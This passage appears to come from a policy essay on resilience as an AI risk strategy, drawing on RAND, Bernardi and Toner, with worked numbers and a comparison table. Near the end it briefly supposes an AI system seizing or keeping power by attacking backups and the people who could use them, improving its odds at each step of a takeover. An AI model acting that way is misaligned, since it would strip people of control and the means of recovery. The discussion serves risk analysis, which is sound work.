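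### Failures that people can survive

In their RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take the idea of resilience from the Cold War. A country that could ride out a nuclear attack and still retaliate didn't have to launch its missiles at the first alarm, and its enemy gained less by attacking first. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry and the systems around it harder to disrupt, and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster however the AI race goes and to leave decision makers with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

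In RAND's model of the race, mutual restraint became stable once the loser's payoff rose from 20 to 60. Resilience could have the same effect by making a loss less disastrous.

But resilience may also make racing less harmful. If it reduces that harm from 10 to 6, the remaining gain of 8 from accelerating is enough to restart the race. Both countries are still better off, because each expects 74 if both accelerate, compared with 50 before. Resilience can therefore reduce the damage from a race without stopping it. Much also depends on whether a rival believes that new countermeasures are purely defensive.

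Jamie Bernardi and colleagues apply a similar idea to society in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Governments find it harder to restrict a capability as more developers acquire it, and restrictions also block good uses. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want to reduce the harm a given capability does once people have it. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. With cyberattacks, for example, police can deter criminals, hospitals can secure their computers, and technicians can restore records afterwards.

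These defences take time. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time available an "adaptation buffer". It runs from when a leading model first has a dangerous ability until many people can get a model with that ability. Only a few rich companies can build the first such model, but matching it gets cheaper each year.

Suppose the first model that can carry out serious cyberattacks costs $1 billion to train, and a criminal group can afford $1 million. The cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000 before the group can train its own. If it falls to a third each year, this buffer lasts just over six years, and if it falls to a tenth, only three. The buffer can end overnight if someone steals the weights or a company publishes a similar model. Adaptive planning suits this case well because the first model provides a signpost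 before the harm becomes widespread, and governments can use that model to find out which defences they need.

Slowing only the leading companies can shorten the buffer. If the leaders reach an ability in month 12 and criminals get it in month 36, society has 24 months to prepare. If the leaders slow down and reach it in month 18, but criminals still get it in month 36, society has only 18 months. Better security lengthens the buffer because it delays the criminals without delaying the warning.

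Resilience works well against misuse and accidents, partly because most criminals want money and so stop well short of destroying society. A power cut or a cyberattack usually leaves somebody unharmed who can help with repairs. A backup generator is useful whether a criminal, a foreign army or a storm cuts the power, so planners don't have to forecast which will come first. Because the defences are already in place, they can also work without any warning.

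They all depend on somebody being left to make repairs. Suppose better defences reduce the damage from ordinary AI accidents by 80 percent, but there is a 0.5 percent chance each year of a disaster from which nobody recovers. Over 50 years, the chance of that disaster is 22 percent with or without the better defences. If planners judge their defences by how well society copes with ordinary accidents, they will see steady progress and may not notice that the larger risk is unchanged.

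The same is true of a takeover by AI or by people who control it. An AI system trying to stay in power would attack the backups and anyone who might use them. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers stay stable enough to make this possible. Recovery plans also require that control, because people who have lost it can't order the repairs.

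Defences can still make such a disaster less likely. In the 20-step cyberattack, cutting the attacker's chance of success at each step from 99 to 95 percent more than halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The same should apply to a takeover that requires many steps. But an AI system that kept improving could bring its chance at each step back up to 99 percent, so the defenders would have to keep improving too. Resilience against this kind of harm gives people time, which helps if they use it to make the systems safe.

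The measures can also interfere with each other. For instance, if companies hide their research better from spies, inspectors will find it harder to verify a halt. The table compares the three approaches, including the problems each can make worse.

| | Speed | Sudden change | Rivals | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building capacity | Shortens the response if governments finish in time and have the power to act | Better tests can find a jump before release but can't predict it | Makes theft harder, but also makes a halt harder to verify | Helps officials stop a dangerous release, but a bad government could use the capacity to entrench itself |
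| Slowing development | Gives people more time for every response | Waiting periods allow checks between models, but a halt may end in a large jump | Gains no more than the leader's advantage unless rivals slow too, and may shorten the buffer against criminals | Delays the dangerous step, but makes it safer only if people learn something useful in the meantime |
| Limiting the damage | Works at any speed once in place, but many defences take years to build | Needs no warning | Makes losing less frightening, but also makes racing less costly | Reduces harm that people can recover from, and can only lower the chance of harm that they can't |
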